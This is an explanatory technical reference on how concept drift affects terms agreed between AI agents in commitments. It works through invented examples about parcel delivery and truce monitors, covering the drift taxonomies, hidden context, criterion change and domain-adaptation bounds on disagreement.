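# Concept Drift and Agreed Terms Between AI Agents

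## What two agents agree on when they agree on a term

In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the process that produces a model's data. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines it as a difference between the probability distributions that observations come from at different times. The cause may be a change in the thing observed, its surroundings or the sensors. The term is usually applied to a single model that learned a category, such as faulty welds, from past examples and makes more mistakes as new examples stop resembling the old ones.

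Something similar can happen between two AI agents that have made a deal, because somebody has to decide which events its words cover. If payment falls due on "delivered goods", the agent that pays and the agent that gets paid must each decide whether what happened was a delivery. Either may decide differently next year. Whether the deal survives that change depends on what the two originally agreed on.

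### A promise with a classification inside it

Research on multi-agent systems (programs that act for different owners and deal with one another) has a standard form for such deals. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, write it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor commits to the creditor that if the antecedent holds, the consequent will hold. In their example, a bookseller called Bookie owes Alice a copy of *Beating the Odds* if she pays 12 dollars. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, gives the example "if you pay, I will deliver the goods". He calls this a practical commitment because it concerns what the debtor will do. In a dialectical commitment, an agent commits only to a claim about what is true.

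*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015), a language for writing commitments as database queries, gives a commitment a short life cycle. Once the antecedent holds, the commitment is "detached", and the debtor owes the consequent outright. Bringing about the consequent discharges the commitment. A detached commitment is violated if the debtor will never discharge it, and a commitment expires if its antecedent can no longer come true. So a debtor who does nothing is in breach only if the antecedent held.

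Two examples recur throughout. In the first, a buyer's agent A commits to a seller's agent B to pay on the condition "delivered goods". Neither agent sees the goods; they have only a courier's scan, a location reading and a photograph. The courier brings about the antecedent, which Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019) allow the creditor or some other agent to do. In *Cupid*, a customer similarly commits to pay at least 90% of the amount due within ten days of shipment, provided that the goods ship within five days of the order. But a shipment in *Cupid* is a row in a database table, and whoever wrote the row had already decided that the thing counted as a shipment.

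In the second example, two monitoring agents, one for each side of a truce, must suspend the truce after a "hostile act". A has a commitment to B and B has one to A, with the same antecedent and the same consequent. Singh remarks that such a mirrored pair might look odd between competitors but is natural in teamwork, where the antecedent comes from outside and the consequent is the team's response. The two monitors are in roughly that position, since they can see radar tracks and camera footage but don't control the guns.

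The same form fits today's language models. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as assistants in a team's chat channel. Each promised a team member to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. The experiment was about who may cancel such a promise, and an automatic message announced when the condition held, so the models didn't have to judge that for themselves. They came closest to judging evidence when a colleague claimed that the promised action had become impossible, for instance because the room was closed. Four of the six models used their checking tool in at most 35% of those runs, and the model that checked most often did so in 65%. Checking a colleague's claim is a different skill from applying a contested term, but these results are a reason not to assume that an agent will look at the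 evidence at all.

### The fact, the rule and the two verdicts

Formal theories of commitment tend to assume that agents already agree on which cases a term covers. In Singh's 2008 logic, the meaning of an elementary proposition such as "delivered" is the set of moments at which it is true. The model labels each commitment with a debtor and a creditor but doesn't assign meanings to particular agents, so "delivered" has the same meaning for all of them.

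Without that assumption, a term becomes a function that each agent uses to turn evidence into a verdict. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) uses this view to certify terms for use between agents. It defines a term's meaning to an agent as the pattern of that agent's verdicts across shared events. Two agents need similar patterns, whatever goes on inside them. (The paper also allows a neutral verdict, but yes and no are enough here.) Its motivating case is a policy agent that tells another agent to "flag high-risk cases". One takes the phrase broadly and the other narrowly, yet both believe they are enforcing the same policy.

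Write x for the evidence about an event. Four further things then need separate symbols, because ordinary talk of "what counts as delivered" runs them together:

- y is the underlying fact, for example whether the goods reached the address.
- f_0 is the agreed rule, the assignment of verdicts to events that both parties accepted at signing.
- f_A(x) is the verdict that agent A gives on the evidence.
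- f_B(x) is the verdict that agent B gives on it.

The agreed rule for parcels, f_0, might label a parcel "delivered" if the scan, location and photograph are all in order, and "not delivered" otherwise. This label can differ from y, because a thief can take a parcel right after the courier photographs it, or the camera can fail when a parcel has arrived safely. The parties settle for f_0 because neither can observe y when payment is due.

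Treating f_0 as complete is also something of an idealisation, because nobody writes down a verdict for every possible event. The parties accept a text, perhaps some worked cases, and perhaps a particular version of a model, and they may dispute what f_0 was for events that these don't cover. The idealisation makes it possible to say precisely what changes later, but it leaves out such disputes.

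Chopra and Singh's 2009 paper names two ways parties can disagree about a commitment: they attach incompatible meanings to messages, or they attach the same meanings but observe different things. The paper treats only the second. Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear. Bob sees a clear sky while Alice sits in a basement, so Bob believes she is committed and she does not. The remedy is a rule that Bob must notify her, which works because "clear" means the same to both of them. If Alice came upstairs, saw a thin haze and would not call it clear, a second notification would not resolve the disagreement. Drift in a term is a difference in meaning, so the discussion from here on assumes that both agents have the same x.

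### Four probabilities and one table

Drift theory describes the world with four probabilities, which can be explained with a small table of counts. Suppose the seller's agent claims that 1,000 parcels were delivered, and someone later finds out what happened to each. The numbers are invented.

| Evidence (x) | Goods arrived | Goods did not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, location and photograph in order | 720 | 30 | 750 |
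| Something missing or wrong | 80 | 170 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

P(x) is how often a given kind of evidence turns up, whether or not the parcel arrived. Here, 750 of 1,000 parcels, or 75%, have everything in order. P(y) is how often the fact itself is true. Here, 80% of the parcels arrived.

The other two have a vertical bar, which means "given". P(y|x) is the probability of the fact given the evidence. Of the 750 parcels with everything in order, 720 arrived, so the probability of arrival given good evidence is 96%. P(x|y) is the probability of the evidence given the fact. Of the 800 parcels that arrived, the same 720 had everything in order, so the probability of good evidence given arrival is 90%. The buyer's agent wants to know P(y|x), since it has the evidence and needs to infer the fact. Someone designing the courier's camera thinks in terms of P(x|y), or what an arrived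 parcel tends to look like.

The four hang together, because both routes must lead to the same 720 parcels:

P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y), or 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

So none of the four can change alone. The kinds of drift that machine learning distinguishes (covariate shift, label shift, real drift) differ in which of the four changes and which stays fixed.

That equation describes only parcels and couriers. It doesn't include f_0 or either agent's verdicts, so an agent can change its own rule (a criterion change) while all four probabilities stay the same. The table does show how accurate the agreed rule was at the start. It gives the right verdict on 720 + 170 = 890 of the 1,000 parcels, or 89%. The buyer pays for 30 parcels that never came and withholds payment for 80 that did. Both parties may find these errors acceptable.

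### Constancy, agreement, accuracy

Asking whether the classification "survives" combines several questions. The three tests below are working criteria for this reference, not an established set from the literature on drift or commitments.

Constancy holds if each party gives an event the verdict it would have received at signing, so that f_A(x) = f_0(x) and f_B(x) = f_0(x). Agreement holds if the two parties give the same verdict on the events that occur, so that f_A(x) = f_B(x). The disagreement rate is the share of those events on which their verdicts differ. Accuracy holds if both parties' verdicts match the underlying facts, so that f_A(x) = y and f_B(x) = y.

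No working agent will meet any of these tests on every event, so each needs a tolerance. For example, the parties might require at least 95% for constancy and agreement, and at least 85% for accuracy. With these tolerances, any one test can fail while the other two pass.

Constancy can fail even while the two agents match each other and give correct verdicts. Suppose a tenth of all parcels go into lockers. At signing, a photograph of a closed locker is weak evidence of delivery, because couriers often take the picture before they find the locker full, so f_0 returns "not delivered". The operator then fits doors that will not shut on an empty compartment, which makes the same photograph good evidence, and both agents start to accept it in the same week. One parcel in ten now gets a verdict that it would not have got at signing, and a buyer who signed on the understanding that lockers do not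 count has a fair complaint.

Accuracy can fail even when nothing else does. Suppose the truce's f_0 classifies a low, unlit flight across the line at night as a hostile act, because only attacking aircraft flew like that at signing. Smugglers then start using drones, and soon most such flights are carrying cigarettes. Neither agent has changed, so both still return "hostile act", and the truce lapses because of a smuggling flight.

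Agreement can fail alone only when the tolerances are above zero, since two agents that always follow f_0 cannot differ from each other, and neither can two agents that always match y. With tolerances, small departures add up, and the disagreement rate can be as large as A's rate of departure from f_0 plus B's. In the example of the 1,000 parcels, the seller's agent might begin to accept 40 whose photographs are too blurred for f_0, while the buyer's agent begins to reject 40 whose photographs satisfy f_0 but show no house number. Each agent departs from the agreed rule on 4% of events, which is within the limit. Each still gets at least 890 − 40 = 850 parcels right, so accuracy holds too. An inspector who examined each agent separately would pass both, even though they now differ on 80 parcels, or 8%.

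On all 80 of those parcels, the seller's agent thinks that payment is due and the buyer's agent does not. The direction matters under Chopra and Singh's 2009 definition of alignment, which requires the debtor to infer every commitment the creditor infers. The reverse case does no harm, since the seller's agent will not complain if the buyer's agent pays before payment is expected. The agreement test still counts mismatches in both directions because, in the truce, each monitor is both debtor and creditor. Any difference there leaves the truce suspended for one side while the other still observes it.

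### Two classifiers and a label that people chose

The survey by Hinder and colleagues describes the standard supervised setting as a stream of labelled pairs, evidence X with label Y, and a model whose errors against those labels are used as a proxy for drift. The only comparison is between the model and the label. When two agents agree on a term, both are classifiers, so each can be compared with the fact, with the agreed rule, and with the other agent.

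The survey mentions federated learning, in which different sites process their own data and engineers must allow for differences between the sites, but the results are combined into one model on a server. A buyer and a seller have no such server. *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015) describes how, for commitments generally, each participant keeps a local projection of the shared state and acts on that. The owner of a single outdated model can fix the problem by adapting it, but if the buyer adapts its agent and the seller does not, the buyer's agent may become more accurate while the two agents agree less often.

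The labels differ too, because some depend on what the parties agreed. Whether a weld is faulty does not depend on what two companies signed, and neither does whether a box lies on the porch, but the parties decide whether a box on the porch is a delivery. Chopra and Singh, in *Cupid*, borrow the philosopher John Searle's phrase and say that events a database records "count as" social events in the appropriate setting. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives a case where the same message counts as two different things. A broker's price quote for a stock only reports the last known price at which it traded, while a merchant's quote can be an offer to sell. How long the offer stands is often a matter of convention as well, perhaps thirty days between businesses and a minute for an airline ticket, and studying the message more closely would not settle either question.

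So the parties have to choose which fact y stands for before they can measure accuracy. The choice is fairly easy for "delivered goods". For "hostile act" it depends more on convention, because the signatories may all agree that a patrol fired into the air and still have to decide whether a warning shot is hostile. If they never said which fact they meant, accuracy has no clear sense, and they can check only constancy and agreement. The verdicts that Schoenegger and colleagues collect are still useful in that case, because the procedure compares them with each other rather than with a fact.

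The parties can change a rule they made. If the buyer and seller both consent to count lockers, f_0 itself changes, and the locker photographs that broke constancy now satisfy it. The change requires the parties' consent, and two agents drifting to the same new reading in the same week does not count as consent.

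## The kinds of drift and how they are defined

Of the 1,000 parcels in the example, 720 had their evidence in order and also arrived. That share, 72%, is a joint probability, written P(x,y), which is how often a certain kind of evidence (x) and a certain fact (y) occur together. Each of the table's four cells has a joint probability, and every other probability can be calculated from these four. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of x and y between two points in time. For the parcels, that means a change in any of the four shares.

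The two sides of the earlier equation, P(x) × P(y|x) and P(y) × P(x|y), are two ways to split this joint probability into factors, and the kinds of drift come from them. A change can affect one factor in a split and leave its partner alone, which gives four possibilities:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays fixed. (Statisticians call the inputs x "covariates".)
- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays fixed.
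- In real drift, P(y|x) changes. In the simplest case P(x) stays fixed.
- P(x|y) can also change while P(y) stays fixed. This has no settled name of its own, and since it usually changes P(y|x) too, it is normally another form of real drift.

### A thousand parcels, before and after

Suppose the parties trace another 1,000 parcels a year after signing. The table gives the counts at signing and the counts they might find after each of four changes. "Faulty" means the scan, the location or the photograph is missing or wrong. All the numbers are invented.

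| Situation | In order, arrived | In order, did not arrive | Faulty, arrived | Faulty, did not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 720 | 30 | 80 | 170 |
| Bad addresses (covariate shift) | 480 | 20 | 160 | 340 |
| Depot thefts (label shift) | 540 | 60 | 60 | 340 |
| Dishonest couriers (real drift) | 600 | 150 | 80 | 170 |
| Blurry cameras (real drift) | 560 | 30 | 240 | 170 |

The same counts give these probabilities, rounded to the nearest percent:

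| Situation | In order | Arrived | Arrived, given in order | Arrived, given faulty | In order, given arrived | In order, given not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 75% | 80% | 96% | 32% | 90% | 15% |
| Bad addresses | 50% | 64% | 96% | 32% | 75% | 6% |
| Depot thefts | 60% | 60% | 90% | 15% | 90% | 15% |
| Dishonest couriers | 75% | 68% | 80% | 32% | 88% | 47% |
| Blurry cameras | 59% | 80% | 95% | 59% | 70% | 15% |

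In the bad-address case, the seller has taken on customers in new suburbs, where the address on file is often wrong. Half of all parcels now have faulty evidence, up from a quarter. Each kind of evidence predicts arrival as well as before, because 96% of the parcels with everything in order still arrive, as do 32% of the others. This is covariate shift, because only the share of parcels with faulty evidence has changed.

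In the depot case, thieves double the share of parcels that never arrive, from 20% to 40%. Missing parcels still leave the same sort of record as before, and so do parcels that arrive. P(x|y) is therefore unchanged, which makes this label shift. But P(y|x) also changes. When the evidence is good, the chance that a parcel arrived falls from 96% to 90%, only because more parcels go missing.

The dishonest couriers photograph a parcel on the doorstep and then leave with it. Of the 750 parcels with everything in order, 120 that would once have arrived no longer do. P(x) is the same as at signing, so someone who watched only the evidence would not notice the change. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that no method can detect this kind of drift without labels. The drift also affects only the parcels with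 everything in order, since those with faulty evidence still have a 32% chance of arriving. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) call such a partial change subconcept drift in *Characterizing Concept Drift*. Their example is a new form of fraud that leaves the older forms unchanged.

In the last case, the usual 800 parcels arrive, but the couriers' new phones take bad photographs, and 160 parcels that would have had good evidence now have faulty evidence. P(x|y) has changed and P(y) hasn't. A parcel with faulty evidence now has a 59% chance of having arrived, so an agent that wanted to be right as often as possible would change its verdict on all such parcels. The dishonest couriers don't have this effect, because an 80% chance of arrival still favours "delivered". Gama and colleagues remark that, for prediction, only changes that affect the decision require adaptation. By that standard, the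 dishonest couriers require none, though the buyer may disagree because it now pays for 150 missing parcels instead of 30.

When addresses go bad, arrivals fall from 80% to 64%, and a seller who looked only at arrivals could easily mistake this for label shift. Identifying the kind of drift requires finding which figures stayed the same.

### How the names piled up

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger, who in 1986 presented STAGGER, an algorithm that learned incrementally from noisy data. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, say the original proposal's point was that noise at one time may turn out to be information at another.

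Widmer and Kubat (1994), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, were more interested in causes. They argued that a concept may depend on a hidden context, which affects the right answer but isn't among the learner's inputs. For example, "mild weather" means different things to people in Siberia and in Central Africa. Another of their cases, closer to an agreement between machines, is a computer cluster in which overloaded units were supposed to pass work to underloaded ones. Whether a unit was overloaded depended on its mix of disk, processor and memory demands, but the system had data only on the lengths of its queues. When the mix changed, the same queue length could correspond to a different answer about whether the unit was overloaded.

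Later authors classified drift by which probability changes. Žliobaitė traces this classification to Kelly and colleagues, who in 1999 listed changes in P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x). Researchers still did not agree on names. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues collected half a dozen names for the general phenomenon, including "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found that some definitions of covariate shift require P(y|x) to stay fixed, while one requires it to change. They proposed "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution, "prior probability shift" for what this report calls label shift, and "concept shift" for a change in how evidence and fact are related. Lu and colleagues knew of this proposal but kept "concept drift" as the general term because more and more publications used it that way.

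Webb and colleagues define class drift as any change in P(y|x) and covariate drift as any change in P(x), so that one change can be both. They call either kind "pure" when the other distribution stays fixed. By these definitions, the dishonest couriers are pure class drift, the bad addresses are pure covariate drift, and the depot thefts and the blurry cameras are each both kinds.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set mixed changes aside because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Souza and colleagues see no reason to think them rare. For example, if a sensor's readings all shift by the same amount in the same direction, both P(x) and P(y|x) will change. The blurry cameras are a similar case, and they also show that whether a change is "mixed" depends partly on how the joint probability is factored. Both factors change if it is written as P(x) × P(y|x), but only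 one changes if it is written as P(y) × P(x|y).

Semantic web research develops shared vocabularies so that programs can exchange data. In this field, "concept drift" means a change in a concept's definition (its intension), the set of things it covers (its extension) or its name (its label). A label here is a word such as "delivered", whereas in machine learning it is the answer for a particular parcel.

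### Real or virtual

The most troublesome names are "real" and "virtual" drift. Gama and colleagues list several earlier meanings of virtual drift. Widmer and Kubat used it in 1993 for apparent drift that comes from an incomplete description of the data, when nothing in reality has changed. Someone else used it for changes in the data that move the boundary between classes, and others used it for changes that don't affect the target concept. Gama and colleagues call drift real if P(y|x) changes, and virtual if P(x) changes without affecting P(y|x).

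Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, call drift virtual if P(x) changes without affecting P(x|y), and real if P(x|y) changes. This definition closely resembles that of Gama and colleagues, which uses P(y|x), but the two give opposite results for two of the parcel cases. The depot thefts change P(y|x) but not P(x|y), so they are real drift for Gama and colleagues and virtual drift for Read and Žliobaitė. The bad addresses change P(x|y) but not P(y|x), so they are virtual drift for Gama and colleagues and real drift for Read and Žliobaitė.

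Žliobaitė, an author of both papers, mentions another usage in her 2010 overview. Any change in P(x|y) is virtual, whether or not P(y|x) also changes, and any change in P(y|x) is real. Under this usage, the blurry cameras would be a case of both virtual and real drift. She concluded that the distinction was not essential in practice, because P(y|x) depends on P(x|y). That is reasonable for someone who will retrain the model in either case, but less helpful to two parties who want to know whether the evidence they agreed on still shows what they thought it did.

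Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, count label shift as virtual drift. They describe it as a change in P(y) that leaves both P(y|x) and P(x|y) fixed. With two possible facts, this can happen only if no evidence is compatible with both. That assumption is reasonable in much of continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks and later tasks often bring new classes, such as pictures of an animal it has never seen. It fails for parcels, because some parcels with good evidence arrive and some don't. When arrivals become rarer, the chance of arrival given good evidence therefore has to fall. Souza and colleagues likewise note that label shift can change P(y|x) when classes overlap.

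From here on, real drift means any change in P(y|x), as Gama and colleagues define it, and virtual drift means covariate shift. This suits the two agents, who rely on P(y|x). Label shift is then usually a special case of real drift. It keeps its own name because P(x|y) stays fixed, so the parties can calculate the new P(y|x) from the new frequency of the fact, which they couldn't do for the blurry cameras.

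### Which causes which

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also define the kinds of shift by whether the inputs produce the label or the label produces the inputs, a causal distinction they take from Fawcett and Flach. Their example of the first is credit card fraud, because what the card's user does determines whether there is fraud. Their example of the second is medical diagnosis, because the disease produces the symptoms. By their definitions, covariate shift occurs only where the inputs produce the label, and label shift only where the label produces the inputs.

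A mechanism often keeps working in the same way when the things that pass through it become more or less common. For example, how a camera records a parcel on a doorstep doesn't depend on how many other parcels thieves took that week. A parcel's arrival produces the photograph, so P(x|y) describes the mechanism, and we would naturally expect label shift when arrivals become rarer.

Covariate shift would be odd if arrival were the only cause of the evidence. In the bad-address case, three figures would have to fall together in exactly the right proportions: the arrival rate from 80% to 64%, the share of arrived parcels with good evidence from 90% to 75%, and the share of missing parcels with good evidence from 15% to 6%. The case is plausible only because a wrong address exists before the van sets off and helps determine whether the parcel arrives.

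Webb and colleagues object that real tasks rarely have one causal direction. Some inputs influence the label, others result from it, and others share a cause with it. With parcels, the address influences arrival, arrival produces the photograph, and heavy rain both delays the van and spoils the picture. They add that many learning systems use only the correlations, whatever caused them. It therefore seems better to use causal direction to judge which shift is likely, and to leave it out of the definitions.

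Webb and colleagues also make a weaker objection, that the definition of prior probability shift excludes a straightforward case because it requires a fixed P(x|y). In their example, two products each make up half of production and have a defect rate of 10%, and the maker then halves the rate for one of them to 5%. P(y|x) has changed for that product, and P(x|y) has changed too, because the product's share of all defective items has fallen from a half to a third. But Webb and colleagues are treating "prior probability shift" as a name for changes in P(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues meant a change in P(y), and their scheme already covers the improved product under concept shift.

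The causal direction for an agreed term can depend on which fact the parties chose to define it. Suppose a truce defines a hostile act as one with hostile intent. The intent produces the radar track, so label shift is likely if attacks become more frequent, and P(x|y) will change if the attackers adopt new tactics. Now suppose the truce defines a hostile act as any crossing of the line by an armed aircraft, and the shared evidence records both the crossing and the weapons. The evidence then determines the label by definition, so P(y|x) is always 0 or 1 and does not change unless the parties amend the truce. A change in how often such crossings happen is covariate shift.

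### Drift from a missing variable

Souza and colleagues define hidden context as information that is missing from the observable features but relevant to the label. Lesort and colleagues give the context a symbol, c, and write the distribution of the data as P(x,y|c), so that drift in the data comes from a change in c. When several contexts are present at once, the chance of the fact given the evidence is an average over them:

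P(y|x) = Σ_c P(c|x) × P(y|x,c)

Σ_c means "add up over all contexts". P(c|x) is how common a context is among events with that evidence, and P(y|x,c) is the chance of the fact when both the evidence and the context are known. P(y|x) can therefore change even if P(y|x,c) never does, because some contexts can become more common and others rarer.

The dishonest couriers might be an example. Suppose that the courier firm uses both its own staff and subcontractors, and nobody records who carried which parcel. When everything is in order, 97.5% of the staff's parcels have arrived and 60% of the subcontractors', and these rates never change. At signing, the staff carry 720 of the 750 parcels with good evidence, of which 702 arrive. The subcontractors carry the other 30, of which 18 arrive. That makes 720 arrivals, or

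0.96 × 0.975 + 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.96.

A year later the firm has cut its staff, who now carry 400 of the 750, and 390 of those arrive. Subcontractors carry the other 350, and 210 of those arrive. In total 600 arrive, or 80%, which matches the figure in the table.

Agents that see only the scan, the location and the photograph face real drift, because arrival is now less likely given the same evidence. If the firm starts to record the carrier, the evidence becomes the pair (x,c), and the chance of arrival given each pair is the same in both years, assuming that the carrier makes no difference when the evidence is faulty. Only the mix of pairs has changed, so the same history now counts as covariate shift. It would also count as virtual drift in Widmer and Kubat's 1993 sense, since the drift appeared only because the description was incomplete.

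Recording more context doesn't always help. If the firm's own staff start to steal, P(y|x,c) changes and the drift is still real. Hinder and colleagues in effect treat the time of an observation as one more variable, and show that drift is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and time. In those terms, drift is real if the date still helps to predict the fact once the evidence is known. Recording the date as context would always remove the drift formally, but a rule that depends on the date gives no guidance about next year's parcels, because nobody has traced any of them yet. A context is useful if it recurs or persists. *Extracting Hidden Context* presents a clustering method that looks for such contexts in past data, assuming that the concept is stable within each one.

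A further difficulty for two parties to a deal is that an agent can have a reason to depart from the rule they agreed. The agreed rule f_0 ignores who carried the parcel. Suppose the buyer's agent learns who the carriers are and starts to reject the subcontractors' parcels because two in five of those parcels never arrive. The agent is then no longer applying the rule that the parties signed.

### When the agent changes and the world does not

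The buyer's agent has then made a criterion change in response to drift in the world. Lesort and colleagues introduce the closest term from continual learning, "criterion drift". The data stay the same, but the criterion by which the algorithm learns changes, for instance its loss function (the penalty that training tries to reduce). Their example is an algorithm that sometimes explores new options and sometimes exploits the ones it knows, with a different loss for each. They say criterion drift affects learning in the same way as real drift, because the expected behaviour changes, but the algorithm's own choices cause the change. Criterion change in an agreement is broader and includes any change in how an agent gives verdicts, whether from a new loss function, a new model version or a new instruction from its owner.

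The distinction matters less in work on a single model, where some standard examples of real drift involve no change in the events. Gama and colleagues describe someone who follows property news while looking for a home. At first, articles about houses to live in are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. This reverses once the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. Webb and colleagues mention that a change in tax law changes which taxpayers count as compliant. A model that predicts the reader's interest or the tax office's ruling can treat either one as a fact about the world.

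In a deal, it matters who made the change. For example, a publisher may have promised a reader a weekly batch of "relevant articles". If the reader's taste then changes, that is a criterion change by one party, and the publisher may object to it. If they rewrite the definition together, they have amended f_0. A data set of articles with the reader's labels would look the same in both cases.

Verdicts also need a different kind of definition from facts. Webb and colleagues describe an older view on which a concept is a function from inputs to labels, and they explain why it doesn't suit many applications: identical inputs can have different labels. At signing, 720 parcels with everything in order arrived and 30 with the same evidence didn't, so no function of x could get all 750 right. But f_0, f_A and f_B are functions of just this kind, because an agent that applies a fixed rule gives the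 same verdict whenever the evidence is the same. (A language model that picks its words partly at random may not, and one would then have to speak of how often it gives each verdict.)

A measure of drift developed for the older view works well for verdicts. Widmer and Kubat report that Helmbold and Long measured the extent of drift as the probability that two successive concepts disagree on a randomly drawn example. Applied to agent A's rule at signing and its rule today, this probability gives the size of A's criterion change. It also gives the disagreement rate when applied to f_A and f_B on the same day.

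Lesort and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm should always be aware of criterion drift, because its own choices cause the drift. In a deal, however, the seller's agent sees the same scans and photographs as the buyer's agent but doesn't see f_A. Unless the buyer discloses the change, the seller's agent can find out only from the verdicts the buyer's agent gives.

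## Covariate shift: different events under an unchanged rule

Covariate shift changes how often each kind of event occurs, but an agent with a fixed rule still gives every event the verdict it would have given at signing. Agreement and accuracy can still change, because both are averages over the events that occur.

### From 2% to 30%

Suppose the two truce monitors classify every flight alike, except that A counts a drone overflight as a hostile act and B doesn't. At signing, drones make up 2% of events, so the disagreement rate is 2% and the monitors pass a test that requires 95% agreement. A few years later, drones are cheap and make up 30% of events, so the disagreement rate is 30%, although neither monitor has changed its rule.

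The general calculation sorts events into kinds, labelled k:

disagreement rate = Σ_k P(k) × d_k

P(k) is the share of events of kind k, and d_k is how often the two agents differ on them. If the kinds are narrow enough, covariate shift changes only the shares. Two agents that agree on every possible event will therefore agree under any mix of events, and a shift can only change how often an existing difference appears. In the example, d_k is 1 for drones and 0 for everything else. If drones vanished from the border, the disagreement rate would fall to zero, but A and B would still read the term differently.

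Covariate shift fully preserves constancy only for agents that followed the agreed rule f_0 exactly. If the parties never settled whether drones count, neither monitor departs from f_0 by answering in its own way. But if f_0 says that drone flights are not hostile, A departed from it on 2% of events at signing and now departs from it on 30%. A still treats each flight as it always did, but it now fails a test that requires 95% agreement with f_0, which it used to pass.

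Accuracy can fail in the same way. In the bad-address case, the agreed rule is still right about 96% of the parcels with everything in order and 68% of the others. But the first group has shrunk from 75% of parcels to 50%, so the rule is now right on 480 + 340 = 820 of 1,000 parcels, or 82%. This is down from 89% and below the 85% the parties wanted.

If the parties have kept each other's verdicts, they can use the formula to estimate future disagreement. Suppose 20 of the first 1,000 events were drone flights and the monitors agreed on all 20. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because monitors that differed on 14% of drone flights would still agree on 20 in a row about one time in twenty. If drone flights grew to 30% of events, that 14% difference would add about 4 percentage points to the overall disagreement rate, using up most of a 5% tolerance. The record provides the least evidence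 about rare events, whose share also has the most room to grow.

### The largest change that a shift can cause

Sometimes the parties have no such record, because one side keeps its verdicts private or the events in question rarely came up. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives a bound that requires only the events themselves. The bound is part of domain adaptation theory, which studies how a classifier built for one set of data performs on another.

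Let H be a class of classifiers that contains both agents' rules, for example all rules that compare a flight's speed and altitude with fixed limits. Write ε_S(h,h′) for the disagreement rate between two classifiers h and h′ under the mix at signing, and ε_T(h,h′) for their disagreement rate under the later mix. (S and T stand for "source" and "target".) Each pair of classifiers has a set of events on which the two differ. The collection of all these sets is HΔH, where Δ is the sign for symmetric difference, meaning whatever belongs to exactly one of two sets. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest change in the probability of any of them:

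d_HΔH(S,T) = 2 × sup |ε_S(h,h′) − ε_T(h,h′)|

Here "sup" is in effect the maximum over all pairs in H. The bound on two agents then takes two lines. Since f_A and f_B are one of the pairs, the maximum is at least as large as their own change:

d_HΔH(S,T) ≥ 2 × |ε_S(f_A,f_B) − ε_T(f_A,f_B)|

|ε_T(f_A,f_B) − ε_S(f_A,f_B)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(S,T)

So half the divergence is the largest change in disagreement that this shift can cause between any two classifiers in the class. The half only cancels the 2 in the definition. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) defines the divergence without the 2, so its version of the bound has no half.

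In the drone example, half the divergence is 30% − 2% = 28 percentage points, assuming that all other flights became rarer in proportion and that H contains two rules that differ on every drone flight and on no others. The monitors' disagreement also rose by 28 points, so the bound is exact in this case.

To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell old events from new ones. A classifier that calls every drone flight "new" and every other flight "old" is wrong about 2% of the old events and 70% of the new ones, so its error rates add up to 0.72. No other classifier has a lower total here, so the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.56, and half of it is again 0.28. This method suits parties who don't trust each other, because it uses only evidence that both already have and neither has to disclose its rule.

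### Why the bound is often loose

Suppose the monitors agree about drones and differ only on weather balloons, which stay at 1% of events throughout. Their disagreement rate stays at 1%. Half the divergence is still 28 points because the drones are still there, so the bound allows a rate of up to 29%. The bound is this high because it covers every pair of rules in the class, and the worst pair may be unrelated to the rules these two agents use.

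The divergence also depends on the size of the class. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with old and new data that lie mixed together. Linear classifiers cannot separate the two, but a non-linear family separates them fairly well, so it gives a much larger divergence for the same data. A language model can express a great many rules, so if the class is wide enough to contain two agents built on such models, the divergence may reflect almost any difference between last year's events and this year's.

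A rich class also requires more data. The survey by Redko and colleagues gives the margin to add when the divergence comes from m events in each period:

4 × √((2 VC(H) log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

VC(H) is the VC dimension, the largest number of events that the class can label in every possible way, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a VC dimension of only 5, with 10,000 events from each period and 95% confidence, half of this margin is about 20 percentage points, which is of little use to two parties who want to keep disagreement under 5%.

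*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) replaces the worst pair with an average over pairs drawn from a chosen distribution on the class. The resulting measure is easier to compute, and the paper proves that it never exceeds half the HΔH-divergence. But an average is reassuring only to someone who makes many such deals, and the buyer has one seller, whose agent can differ by more than the average.

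### Disagreement discrepancy

The same theory has a bound for accuracy, which is what most of its users want. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are a classifier's error rates before and after the shift, then, leaving the sampling margin aside,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ

where λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier in H can achieve. Ben-David and colleagues need λ because the true labels may not match any rule in the class. The proof compares h with that best classifier and then applies the disagreement bound to the two of them.

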